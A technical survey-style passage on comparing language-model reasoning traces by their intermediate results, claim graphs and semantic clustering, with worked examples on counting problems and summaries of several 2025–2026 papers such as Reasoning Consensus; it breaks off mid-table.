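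Yeo and colleagues cluster right and wrong attempts together, without telling the judge which are correct. For failures in which the original model had shown little uncertainty at the key decisions, they measured how often a trained model used the same strategy and again got a wrong answer. The rate was 34.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 23.6% after their own method, which penalises confident steps in failed attempts more heavily. Wrong answers can therefore recur with a recognisable strategy, but these rates don't show whether the strategy was unsound or the model kept making mistakes while carrying out a sound one.

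## Comparing traces by their intermediate results

We can tell an unsound strategy from repeated mistakes in a sound one only if we know what each trace computed and where those computations diverged. Wording is a poor guide to this, so several methods compare only the equations or values in each trace.

### From a solution to its computation flow

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) reduces each solution to a computation flow, the sequence of its arithmetic steps in a standard form. A language model, Qwen3-32B, extracts these steps. Its instructions are to write one step per line using only digits and operators, to replace phrases like "the remainder" with the actual number, and to leave out steps that don't lead to the final answer.

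In their example, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The solution says that 16 − 7 = 9 eggs are left and that they bring in 9 × 2 = $18. Its computation flow is:

- 3 + 4 = 7
- 16 − 7 = 9
- 9 × 2 = 18

The first line never appears in the solution, so the flow includes a step that was only implied. Filling in implied steps makes terse and wordy solutions comparable. But a model that does this might also correct a wrong step, which would hide the error, and the instructions don't forbid such corrections. The last line contains the answer, so it has to be removed before clustering.

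Troshin and colleagues measure variety as the number of distinct steps in a set of solutions divided by the total number of steps. Two copies of the flow above score 3/6, or 50%. Suppose the second trace instead subtracts the eggs for each use separately: 16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18. The score rises to 5/6, or 83%, although this is hardly a different approach.

They tested five Qwen3 models on GSM8K and compared three ways of getting several solutions. With independent sampling, 31% to 48% of the steps were distinct, depending on the model. Asking for several different solutions in one response gave 56% to 65%, and asking for one new solution at a time, with the earlier ones in view, gave 56% to 80%. Part of the single response's advantage comes from the formula, which gives a higher minimum score when there are fewer solutions. Five identical flows score 20%, while two score 50%,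 and the single responses contained only 2.3 to 3.9 usable solutions on average, against 4.2 to 5 for the other methods. Asking for one solution at a time avoids this problem, but it lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-14B, from 94% to 73%.

Variety in computation also differed from variety in wording. Under independent sampling, the model with the most varied wording had the least varied steps, and vice versa.

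GSM8K is a limited test of whether computation flows can identify approaches. When Lee and colleagues searched for problems with at least three workable approaches, only 9 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems qualified (0.7%), compared with 33% of MATH problems and 49% of a set of olympiad problems. Their filter also rejected problems with short solutions, which probably lowered the GSM8K figure. Even so, most of the variety Troshin and colleagues measured is likely variation within an approach. Their solutions also disagreed little, with each set containing at most 1.25 different answers on average.

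### Counting distinct equations

Comparing solutions by their equations is an older method than the computation flow. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used it to remove near-duplicates from training data. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training question and kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations. LLaMA-7B averaged 53.3 correct solutions per question but only 5.25 distinct lists. The larger LLaMA-33B averaged 88.7 correct solutions and 2.78 distinct lists.

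Even these low counts probably overstate the number of approaches, because 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 count as different equations. Yuan and colleagues kept such variants to teach the model that the order can change.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, measured diversity as the share of distinct equations among all the equations in a set of solutions. They found that solutions became less diverse as models trained on their own output, even while accuracy rose. *DIVE* (2025) counts distinct sequences of equations. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) scores each correct trace by the share of its formulas that occur in no other correct trace.

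Suppose four of five traces on the egg problem add 3 and 4 first, and the fifth subtracts them one at a time. The set has 5 distinct equations out of 15 (33%) and two distinct sequences. Two of the fifth trace's three equations appear in no other trace, so it scores 0.67 on the last measure, while the others score 0. If two of the five traces subtract one at a time, every equation appears in at least two traces and all five score 0. The last measure can therefore identify a single trace that takes a rare route, but not a pair that shares one.

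Solutions can use different equations and still share an approach. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with DIVER, which rewards variety in text or equations, equation variety rose sharply in sets of four solutions that shared an approach but stayed fairly constant in sets that mixed two approaches.

### Aligning two traces claim by claim

Counting equations one by one discards their order. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a comparison that keeps the order, to flag correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. In their example, someone buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. A trace computes 55 − 40 = 10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" to reach the correct profit of $15. A majority vote would accept this trace, but its intermediate results include a 10 that would not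 appear in sound traces.

The method first puts numbers, units and variable names into a standard form and splits each trace into an ordered list of claims. It treats equations as matching if they are symbolically equivalent. For claims in words, a classifier estimates the probability that each claim entails the other, which gives a distance:

d(c, c′) = 1 − ½[p(c ⇒ c′) + p(c′ ⇒ c)]

Shukla and colleagues prefer this to embeddings, which can place contradictory claims close together.

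The next step is to pair the claims of two traces without changing their order. Each pair adds its distance to a total, and each unpaired claim adds 1. The distance between the traces is the lowest total any such pairing can give, divided by the number of claims in the longer trace. It ranges from 0, when every claim matches, to 1.

Stability is then 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of traces that give the most common answer. Low stability is meant to warn that the traces agree on the answer but not on the reasons for it. But stability can also be low when the traces split between two sound approaches, as Shukla and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose ten traces on the seating problem give the answer 48, five by gluing Ann and Ben together and five by subtraction, with a distance of 0 within each approach and 1 between them. In 25 of the 45 pairs, the two traces use different approaches,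 so stability is 1 − 25/45 = 0.44, even though both approaches are sound.

The full score is a weighted geometric mean of four measures: stability, the validity of the steps, how well the steps support the answer, and how much the sampled answers agree. With equal weights and the other three measures at 0.9, reducing stability from 0.9 to 0.44 lowers the score from 90 to 75. Ten traces that make the same mistake in the same way still have perfect stability.

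Shukla and colleagues have not yet run the experiments. They plan to draw 16 traces per problem from models in three families, on GSM8K and MATH, and to have people label 2,400 responses. One planned comparison removes stability from the score to see whether it contributes. The numbers in the paper, such as a 10% rate of correct answers with invalid reasoning, are planning assumptions, so there is no evidence yet that the method works.

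Stability only covers traces that reach the same answer, so it can't explain why answers differ. The alignment distance can also compare traces with different answers.

### Three traces and their first mismatch

Take the question of how many four-digit numbers contain at least one 7. Here are three invented traces.

| Step | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9999 − 999 = 9000 | 9999 − 999 = 9000 | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1000 |
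| 2 | 8 × 9 = 72 | 8 × 9 = 72 | 8 × 10 × 10 = 800 |
| 3 | 72 × 9 = 648 | 72 × 9 = 648 | 8 × 9 × 10 = 720 |
| 4 | 648 × 9 = 5832 | 648 × 9 = 5822 | 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 |
| Answer | 9000 − 5832 = 3168 | 9000 − 5822 = 3178 | 1000 + 800 + 720 + 648 = 3168 |

Trace 1 counts all four-digit numbers and subtracts those without a 7. Trace 2 does the same but miscalculates the last product. Trace 3 groups the numbers into four cases by the position of their first 7 and adds up the counts.

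A majority vote groups traces 1 and 3 because they give the same answer. Comparing intermediate results instead groups traces 1 and 2, which agree for three steps and first differ at step 4, while traces 1 and 3 differ from step 1. If equal values have distance 0 and unequal values distance 1, and we leave out the final answers, trace 1 is 0.25 from trace 2 and 1 from trace 3. The mismatch at step 4 also shows where to look for the slip, in the product 648 × 9.

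Kim and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Semantic Branching*, tested a related idea. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write seven traces for each of 500 MATH problems. If the answers differed, they took one trace from each answer group, aligned the steps in order and scored every point k at which a trace of m steps could be cut:

J(k) = (√(k(m − k)) / m) × (average similarity up to step k − average similarity after it)

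The square root gives more weight to cuts near the middle. If similarity is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, J for the four steps of traces 1 and 2 is 0.14 for a cut after step 1, 0.25 after step 2 and 0.43 after step 3. The best cut is therefore after step 3, just before the slip. Kim and Lee kept the trace up to the cut, showed the model at most three steps from the rival trace, and had it write a new solution.

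All seven answers agreed on 284 problems. The other 216 received 576 new solutions in total, and the number of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 445 to 455. Kim and Lee did not compare this with 576 extra solutions sampled in the ordinary way, so the gain may come from more attempts alone.

Their method also compares steps by shared words and four-character strings, not by values. It would rate the correct "648 × 9 = 5832" and the incorrect "648 × 9 = 5822" as quite similar, so it could easily overlook the slip. *FinChain* (2025), a benchmark of financial problems, combines text similarity with a check on whether each step's result matches a reference solution. Keeping the two scores separate would help sort traces, since similar text with a different value suggests a slip, while differences in both suggest another approach.

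### Cases that mislead the comparison

The first mismatch separates the three traces cleanly, but other traces on the same problem are harder to place.

| Trace | Intermediate results | Answer | First mismatch with trace 1 | Distance from trace 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late slip (trace 2) | 9000, 72, 648, 5822 | 3178 | Step 4 | 0.25 |
| Another approach (trace 3) | 1000, 800, 720, 648 | 3168 | Step 1 | 1 |
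| Same approach, reordered | 72, 648, 5832, 9000 | 3168 | Step 1 | 0.5 |
| Early slip | 9000, 74, 666, 5994 | 3006 | Step 2 | 0.75 |
| Different reading | 10000, 81, 729, 6561 | 3439 | Step 1 | 1 |

The reordered trace makes the same calculations as trace 1 but finds the 9000 last, so its first mismatch is at step 1, as if it took a different approach. Alignment does better because it can match the other three values, but it still places this correct trace further from trace 1 than the trace with the late slip.

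*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) avoids the problem by using a graph, in which each computation is a node linked to the computations that depend on it. Two traces are equivalent if they have the same computations, values and dependencies. The final subtraction uses both the 9000 and the 5832, and neither depends on the other, so their order doesn't matter. Regrouping is still a problem because it changes the graph. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 1, 2 and 4 either as 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7 or as 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 5 = 7.

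Different approaches can also include the same equation. Traces 1 and 3 both calculate that 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 three-digit numbers contain no 7. Trace 1 then adds a fourth digit that isn't 7, while trace 3 puts a 7 at the end. A procedure that linked traces whenever they shared a value would merge the two approaches.

Such meeting points seem to be common. *ConsensusBench* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to extract the conclusions that recur across correct solutions written by several models, and collected an average of 6.80 per problem over 5,577 problems. Because the extraction looked for recurring conclusions, this figure doesn't show how much of a typical trace is shared. But it suggests that a few shared values are weak evidence of a shared approach, which also matters for methods that merge the claims of many traces into one graph. The shared conclusions are more useful for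 spotting errors, because correct traces contained 17 to 34 percentage points more of them than incorrect ones, depending on the model.

The early slip is the hardest of these cases to handle by comparing values. The trace miscalculates 8 × 9 as 74, which changes every later value. Its distance from trace 1 is already 0.75 and would approach 1 in a longer trace, even though the later steps are correct calculations from a wrong starting value. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls the original mistake a native error and the steps that inherit it accumulation errors.

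One method has a language model link each step in a trace to the earlier steps it relies on, and then check the step against only those. This raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. On MATH, GPT-4o found 90% of the true links, but 31% of the links it proposed were wrong.

With such links, one could replace each inherited number with a reference to the step that produced it. Step 3 would then be "multiply the result of step 2 by 9" in both Trace 1 and the trace with the early slip, and the two would differ only in the slip itself. The links also show which later results a slip affects, which can't be determined from its position alone. If a trace miscalculates 9999 − 999 as 8990, its first mismatch is at step 1, but no other intermediate result changes because only the final subtraction uses that number.

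Replacing numbers with references makes the last trace in the table look the same as trace 1, even though it is based on interpreting the question as one about four-digit codes from 0000 to 9999. Both traces multiply and subtract in the same pattern. Checking the arithmetic at the first mismatch helps distinguish this different interpretation from a calculation error, because 8 × 9 = 74 is false, while every equation in the trace about codes is true.

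But a trace can contain a mistake even if every equation in it is true. For example, it might start from 9000 but allow a leading zero when counting the numbers without a 7, which gives 9000 − 6561 = 2439. That answer is wrong under both readings, and finding the mistake requires reading the words that explain what each number counts.

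## Merging the claims of twelve traces to find where two answers part

When comparing numbers is not enough, we can compare the claims that traces make in words. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) break each trace into claims, merge matching claims into a single graph, and count how many traces state each one. A reader can then follow two rival answers back to the step where they diverge. The method is barely better than a majority vote at picking the right answer, but the graph can help a reader distinguish a mistake from a different interpretation.

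### From twelve traces to one graph

The traces come from four small open models of different families: Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Phi-4. Each model answers the question three times at temperature 0.6. A split in the answers may reflect differences between models as well as variation among one model's samples.

A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, then turns each trace into a graph of claims. Each claim is one self-contained sentence, labelled as a fact from the question, a planning step, a reasoning step or the conclusion. The graph groups each claim's premises into bundles. The premises in a bundle support the claim only together, while separate bundles are alternative justifications. If a trace contains an objection to a claim, the objection's premises form a bundle that counts against the claim.

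The extractor receives the trace's final answer, and its instructions require every claim to lead to the conclusion. This could turn hesitant reasoning into a tidy argument. Giving the extractor the answer also breaks the condition that a clustering must not have access to it. The effect is probably limited, because the later merging compares claims one at a time, but a test of whether claims predict answers would have to leave out the conclusions.

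To merge claims, a clustering procedure first groups those of the same type by their embeddings, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.55, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. A language model then compares the claims within each group and separates those that differ in their numbers, in the people or things they mention, or in whether they assert or deny something. The threshold is low because the language model can split a bad group but can't reunite claims that were placed in different groups.

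Parulekar and colleagues tried leaving out each stage on one of their three sets of traces, where the full method answered 69.9% of questions correctly and a majority vote 68.9%. When the language model checked individual pairs of claims instead of groups, accuracy was 69.1%, and each question took 1,247 calls instead of about 17. Accuracy fell to 67.5%, below the majority vote, when they accepted the embedding groups without a check. Embeddings tended to merge calculations that looked alike but had different numbers, which would hide mistakes.

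### How a claim gets its weight

The weight of a claim v depends on how many traces state it and on how well they support its premises:

W(v) = max(0, α⁺Φ⁺ − α⁻Φ⁻)

Here α⁺ is the share of traces that argue for the claim, which Parulekar and colleagues call its attestation, and α⁻ is the share that argue against it. Φ⁺ is the strength of the strongest bundle for the claim, and Φ⁻ is the strength of the strongest bundle against it. A bundle is as strong as its weakest premise. Facts from the question need no premises, so they have Φ⁺ = 1.

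Suppose the claim that Ann and Ben can sit together in 48 ways appears in nine of twelve traces on the seating problem. Six of the nine treat the pair as one unit, and three subtract the seatings that keep them apart. The premise that six people sit at a round table appears in all twelve traces, so it has weight 1, and every other premise depends directly on it.

- Gluing uses the claims "24 arrangements of the five units" and "2 orders for the pair". Six traces state each, so each weighs 6/12 × 1 = 0.5, and the bundle has strength 0.5.
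- Subtracting uses the claims "120 seatings in all" and "72 with the pair apart". Three traces state each, so the bundle has strength 0.25.
- The claim "48 ways" has α⁺ = 9/12 = 0.75 and takes the stronger bundle, so Φ⁺ = 0.5.
- No trace argues against it, so W = 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

If all nine traces had joined the pair, the weight would have been 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. The weight is higher when traces agree on the route as well as the result. The formula also multiplies at every step, so a chain of claims that each appear in half the traces loses half its weight at each step. The score therefore depends partly on how finely the extractor divides an argument.

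Each final answer has its own node, supported by every trace that gives that answer, and the method chooses the answer with the highest weight. The graph also keeps the best-supported line of argument leading to each rival answer.

### A slip and a rival reading in tax law

Two examples from SARA, a set of questions about US tax law, show what these lines of argument can add to a vote count. Each question contains a statute, a short case and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the statute entails or contradicts the hypothesis.

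In one example, the traces split 6–6 between two answers, so a majority vote could only pick at random. In the graph, one answer goes back to a miscomputed step. This is a slip, so a reader can settle the disagreement by redoing the calculation. But only two of the six traces that gave this answer state the step. The other four may have made different mistakes, or made the same one in words that the procedure failed to match.

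In the other example, eight traces answer "contradicted" and four give the correct answer, "entailed". Both arguments start from the same statute and the same two facts about a family, then diverge at a single step. In the majority's argument, that step is that Bob is Alice's uncle, which makes Alice the taxpayer. In the minority's argument, it is that Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother, which makes Bob the taxpayer. US tax law lists a taxpayer's uncles and nieces in separate clauses, so the answer depends on who the taxpayer is.

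Both inferences about the family are true, so checking them against the facts of the case would reveal no error, just as checking the arithmetic revealed none in the trace that counted four-digit codes. The traces disagree about how to read the question, although here the statute settles which reading is right.

Locating the disagreement didn't correct the answer. Four traces include the minority's step and only three include the majority's, but eight reach the majority's conclusion, and the method outputs "contradicted", as a majority vote would. It does keep the minority's argument where a reader can find it. The graph also leaves much of the split unexplained, because at most seven of the twelve traces include either step, and at least five have no clear place on either side. Calculating how much of the disagreement lies between approaches would require assigning those traces too.

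### Two routes to the same answer

When traces justify the same claim in different ways, the graph records each justification as a separate bundle. One example comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It asks for the probability that a measurement on a quantum system gives 0, and nine of the twelve traces choose the correct answer, 1/3. The calculation compares the state of the system, a vector ψ, with the unit vector v that corresponds to a result of 0. One route scales ψ to length 1 before comparing them:

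|v · (ψ/‖ψ‖)|² = 1/3

The other compares them first and divides by the squared length of ψ at the end:

|v · ψ|² / ‖ψ‖² = 2/6 = 1/3

Four traces include the final step of each route. The two formulas differ only in when they divide by the length of ψ, and both need the same v, so a mistake in v would give both the same wrong answer. Parulekar and colleagues nevertheless describe the routes as independent calculations and treat their agreement as evidence for the answer. A judge following Huang and colleagues' instructions would probably count the two routes as a single strategy.

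The difference is clearer for a question about where Clara would look for a vase. All twelve traces answer that she would look in the display window. One line of argument is the direct claim that she would look where the vase is, while another establishes where it is and rules out the other places.

### Accuracy and what readers gain

Parulekar and colleagues tested the method on 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks, covering tax law, science, medicine, logic and reasoning about stories. They ran every question three times with new traces. The method answered 69.4% correctly, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote over the same traces. The results depended strongly on how close the vote was:

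| Lead of the top answer over the runner-up | Share of questions | Majority vote correct | Merged graph correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (tie) | 5.3% | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| Under 25 points | 13.6% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| 25 to under 50 points | 16.9% | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| 50 points or more, not unanimous | 40.2% | 74.3% | 74.2% |
| Unanimous | 24.0% | 87.4% | 87.4% |

The method's whole gain over the vote comes from ties. It got about 22 more of the 257 ties right across the three runs, but lost about four answers elsewhere. The gain on ties is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 16.9 points. In one murder mystery, two suspects had six votes each, and the method broke the tie correctly. Five to seven traces stated the steps that weighed the evidence against the real murderer, while only one or two stated the corresponding steps against the other suspect.

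The method also uses 4.1 times as many tokens as the vote, enough to sample about 49 traces instead of twelve. Two alternatives, Mixture-of-Agents and ReConcile, have the models read and revise one another's answers. They scored 70.3% and 69.5% with about half the tokens.

Traces from a single model are more directly relevant to why a model gives different answers to the same question. In earlier experiments, Parulekar and colleagues drew 20 traces per question from one model at a time. With the weak Llama 3.2 3B, merging was more accurate than voting on the tax questions (58.4% versus 55.4%) but slightly less accurate on the logic questions. With the stronger Qwen 2.5 32B, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other on all six benchmarks.

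The graph may be more useful to a person trying to understand a disagreement. Eighteen graduate students each studied six questions, two in each of three formats: the two rival arguments from the graph, the twelve full traces with a vote count, or a transcript of the models debating. They had to identify the main point behind most of the attempts and where the attempts diverged. Raters who had not seen the graphs wrote the answer keys.

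The students did equally well with the graph and with the full traces (82%), and about as well with the debate (79%). They rated the graph as taking less effort than the full traces, by 0.9 points on a five-point scale, and tended to finish sooner with it (p = 0.06). This is partly because the graph format leaves out the traces, so there is much less to read. It is encouraging that the students understood the disagreement just as well without the traces, but a study with 36 trials per format could easily miss a difference of ten points.

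### How reliable the claims and merges are

A label such as "said by 4 of 12 attempts" depends on a language model's judgement of what each trace claims and which claims match. The students checked a sample of 30 extracted steps and judged 64% to be fully grounded in the source text. They also checked 90 pairs of steps, and agreed with 83% of the decisions to merge and 98% of the decisions to keep steps apart. About one merge in six was therefore doubtful, and each wrong merge makes a claim look more widely shared than it is.

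The 98% is less reassuring than it looks because most pairs of steps don't match anyway. Clustering at 0.55 discards 83.1% of all pairs, and the language model would have accepted 1.7% of those as matches. Out of every 1,000 pairs, clustering therefore misses about 14 matches, while at most 169 pairs reach the language model.

Whether the method works can depend on the extractor. When Parulekar and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B for both extraction and merging, accuracy on one set of traces fell from 69.9% to 68.3%, below the 68.9% achieved by majority vote. The loss was largest on science and medicine, where the model has to restate technical content precisely.

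Identifying how claims depend on one another seems harder than identifying the claims. The four claim types in *Reasoning Consensus* come from a more detailed scheme in *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Human annotators applied that scheme very consistently. A language model scored 0.865 against their labels for the type of each step but only 0.646 for the links between steps, where 1 is a perfect match. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) extracted similar graphs from traces on logic puzzles and found 75.5% of 200 inferences fully correct, counting a single missing premise as an error. The weight formula is sensitive to such errors because one wrong premise can become the weakest in its bundle.

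Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, tested whether repeated extraction from models' reasoning about medical diagnoses gives the same graph. Across ten traces, the average similarity was 0.825 out of 1, but much of this came from the general shape of the graphs. On clinical content alone, the similarity was 0.43. Patel, a physician, also compared 30 graphs with their source texts and found that 98.4% of the links were correct. Both results can be true because two faithful extractions can select different claims or word the same claim differently, and the content measure counted only exact matches. Merging claims by meaning would fix the differences in wording but could not restore a claim that one extraction had left out. A difference as small as four traces against three, as in the tax case, might not appear again in a second extraction.

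### Why different correct approaches bring no gain

The method favours answers whose traces share the same steps, which puts an answer with several sound arguments at a disadvantage. Suppose the vote on the seating problem is tied 6–6 between 48, the intended answer, and 288. If all six traces for 288 use the same steps, the claim "288 ways" has weight 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the six traces for 48 divide evenly between gluing and subtracting, the claim "48 ways" has weight 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. 288 wins because the formula takes the stronger of the two bundles for 48 instead of adding them.

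Parulekar and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how many merged steps two traces share, as a percentage of all the steps in either. Traces with the right answer overlapped 8.4 points more than traces with the leading wrong answer where the method corrected the vote, and 6.4 points less where it overturned a correct vote. On questions where the two methods were both right or both wrong, the difference was only 0.8 points. Correct traces therefore don't generally share many more steps than wrong ones do, so there is little difference for the weights to reflect.

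The problem is clearest on FOLIO, a logic benchmark. On questions whose correct answer is "uncertain", the method scored 75.8% and the vote 79.7%. In one case, seven traces reached the correct answer, "uncertain", and five reached "true". The wording of the seven conclusions varied so much that only three merged, compared with four of the five for "true", so the method chose "true". There may be more ways to explain why something doesn't follow than to derive a definite result.

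Mixing models makes it more likely that a correct argument is present, but less likely that several traces will corroborate it. At least one of twelve traces was correct for 93.6% of questions with the mixed pool, compared with at most 87.0% with any single model. However, correct traces from different models shared 28.5% of their steps, while correct traces from the same model shared 36.9%.

### When many traces share a mistake

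The main objection to counting traces is that many of them may state the same false claim, because models can share mistakes. Voting fails for the same reason. Parulekar and colleagues give an example about a newborn with a defect in the abdominal wall. Six traces call the defect an omphalocele, and the method includes this step in an argument that ends by diagnosing gastroschisis, a different condition. The final answer happens to be right. They acknowledge that agreement made the wrong step look reliable, but reply that the graph displays the step, so a reader can catch it. To do that, the reader must know the difference between the two conditions.

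Drawing traces from different model families might seem to make shared mistakes rarer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it helps very little. They had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

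p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 when simple classifiers read the judgements from the models' internal activity. For two models that each accept a quarter of false claims, this would reduce shared errors only from 13.0% to 11.1%. The measured rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues studied judgements of fixed claims, and they note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

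Some methods rely on consensus even more heavily. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, merge five traces into a graph, delete weakly supported links and write a new solution from what remains. A link found in only one of the five traces can score at most 0.2, below the 0.3 cutoff, so the method always deletes it, even if it belongs to the only correct argument. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can amplify a mistake many traces share. Their method beat voting on most of their tests, but consensus may not be the main reason, since on one set of olympiad problems it scored 75.6% with five traces and 73.8% with one.

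The alternative is to use the graph to find the disputed claim and then check whether that claim is true. Berdoz and colleagues can automate this check because a program can test a claim about a logic puzzle against the puzzle itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to ordinary questions in *Beyond Answer Voting*, using a larger language model as the checker. They align the claims of three traces, pick out conflicting pairs, and show them to the checker without the traces' final answers. If the checker refutes a claim that the majority's answer depends on, the original model writes a new solution.

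In one of their examples, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, and another 60 leave. The question is how many return when all the bees still outside come back. The three traces give 90, 15 and 75. The first adds 30 and 60 correctly but does not subtract the 15 bees that have already returned. The conflicting claim, (30 − 15) + 60 = 75, reveals the omission, and the new solution gives 75.

Across five benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 72.1% under voting to 72.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 66.2% to 66.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen2.5-7B, it corrected 63 wrong answers but made 29 right ones wrong. In one such case, two of the three traces had the correct answer, that a statement was false, but the checker missed a contradiction and the new solution's answer was "uncertain".

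Checking claims in this way can recover a correct minority answer, but only if at least one trace disagrees with the others. Liu and colleagues' method leaves unanimous answers unchanged. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote got 1,306 questions wrong. The method corrected 60 of the 442 where at least one trace had the right answer, and three of the 864 where none did.

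## A thousand traces on one prompt: clusters of steps and clusters of approaches

Twelve traces can easily miss an approach used 1% of the time, but a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten examples of it. A team supervised by Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, collected samples of this size for single prompts and clustered them at two scales, grouping short steps by meaning and longer stretches of text by approach. Most of the traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025.

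### From sentences to a graph of steps

Traces on the same prompt repeat many of the same steps. In one set, "2 divides product: yes" and "That's divisible by 2 obviously" are the same check in different words. The team calls its method for merging such steps semantic step clustering.

A hand-written decision tree first cuts each trace into chunks that each do one thing, such as asserting a fact, checking a condition or stating a provisional answer. The team preferred chunks to sentences because one sentence can combine several ideas, though sentences later worked almost as well.

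The procedure then embeds every chunk and starts with each chunk in its own cluster. It measures the similarity of two clusters by the least similar pair of chunks between them, merges the two clusters that score highest, and repeats until no two clusters score 0.75 or more. Any two chunks in a finished cluster therefore have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Parulekar and colleagues set a much looser condition, an average similarity of 0.55.

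Some clusters with the same meaning stay separate because a single pair of chunks falls below the threshold. If two clusters have an average similarity above 0.75, GPT-4o mini takes a few sentences from each and outputs whether they should be merged. Each "yes" links the two clusters. The Leiden algorithm, a standard way to find densely linked groups in a network, then determines which groups of clusters to merge. Each group must contain at least half of its possible links.

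Each trace is now a path through a graph whose nodes are clusters. On the six test prompts, a trace had 316 tokens on average and passed through 33 nodes, and the graph took up 1/35 as much space as the original text. These traces are short compared with those in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), where traces on harder maths problems averaged 4,208 tokens.

Here the language model can only merge clusters, whereas Parulekar and colleagues use a language model to split them. If the embeddings put 648 × 9 = 5832 and 648 × 9 = 5822 in the same cluster, no later step separates them, and the arithmetic error disappears from the graph. The higher threshold makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The team inspected its clusters by eye and found most sensible, with occasional bad ones.

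*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) builds a similar graph and labels a wrong trace a "near miss" if it follows the same plan as a correct trace and agrees with it on most intermediate quantities. This label is possible only if the graph keeps steps with different numbers separate.

### How the first version drifted

The team's first version merged any two chunks that were similar enough, then any two clusters that GPT-4o mini classified as alike. Some clusters combined unrelated ideas because of what the team calls semantic drift, in which each chunk resembles the next but the first and last have little in common.

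Take four steps from the seating problem:

- A: Ann and Ben form a block.
- B: The block and the other four people make five units.
- C: Five units can go round the table in 24 ways.
- D: There are 24 × 2 = 48 seatings.

Suppose neighbouring steps have similarities of 0.80 (A and B), 0.78 (B and C) and 0.82 (C and D). Steps two apart have similarities of 0.60 (A and C) and 0.58 (B and D), and the similarity between A and D is only 0.30.

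| Rule for merging | Result |
|---|---|
| Any one pair reaches 0.75 | One cluster: A, B, C, D |
| The average over pairs reaches 0.55 | One cluster: A, B, C, D |
| Every pair reaches 0.75 | Two clusters: A and B, C and D |

The second rule merges the first two steps with the last two, because their average similarity is 0.565, which is just enough. The third rule keeps them separate because the similarity between A and D is 0.30. The method doesn't consult GPT-4o mini about this pair of clusters either, because 0.565 is below the required 0.75.

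The Leiden step guards against the same chain effect among the model's decisions. A chain of five clusters, each matched only to its neighbors, has four of ten possible links, too few for Leiden to keep them together. The team also tried requiring every possible link but found this too strict.

Drift makes it hard to explain why traces reach different answers. If a cluster absorbs most of a solution, nearly every trace will pass through it, whatever answer the trace reaches, so that doesn't help explain the split.

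### Predicting the end of a trace from its beginning

Compact clusters may still be useless, so the team tested whether the graph could predict something outside itself: how often the model answers correctly when it continues a partial trace. For each prompt, the team took about 100 prefixes, the openings of traces cut at a random point, and had the model continue each one 150 times. With 150 continuations, the standard error of the share of correct answers is at most about four percentage points.

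To make a prediction, the procedure turns a prefix into a sequence of nodes and looks for stored traces with a similar sequence. It slides a window of the same length along each stored trace and finds the longest series of nodes that the window and the prefix share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each shared node v adds

1 − H(v)

to the score, where H(v) is the entropy, in bits, of right and wrong answers among the traces that pass through v. A node whose traces are right half the time adds nothing. One whose traces are right 60% of the time adds 0.03, and one at 90% adds 0.53. A stored trace that shares just the last of these with the prefix therefore beats one that shares both of the others. The 20 traces with the highest scores determine the prediction, weighted by score.

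The team tuned this procedure on an AIME problem and tested it on six puzzles of its own. Four of the puzzles give two answers to choose from, and another closely resembles the AIME problem. One puzzle is to count the total number of holes after a bagel lying flat on a table is cut vertically through the middle. The answer is zero, because both pieces are C-shaped. The traces for that puzzle came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it was too hard for gpt-oss-20b.

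The measure of error was the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses heavily. The graph had the lowest average error over the six puzzles:

| Method | Result compared with the graph |
|---|---|
| Same procedure with embeddings of chunks or sentences, no clusters | Considerably worse |
| Similarity between the whole prefix and whole traces | Considerably worse |
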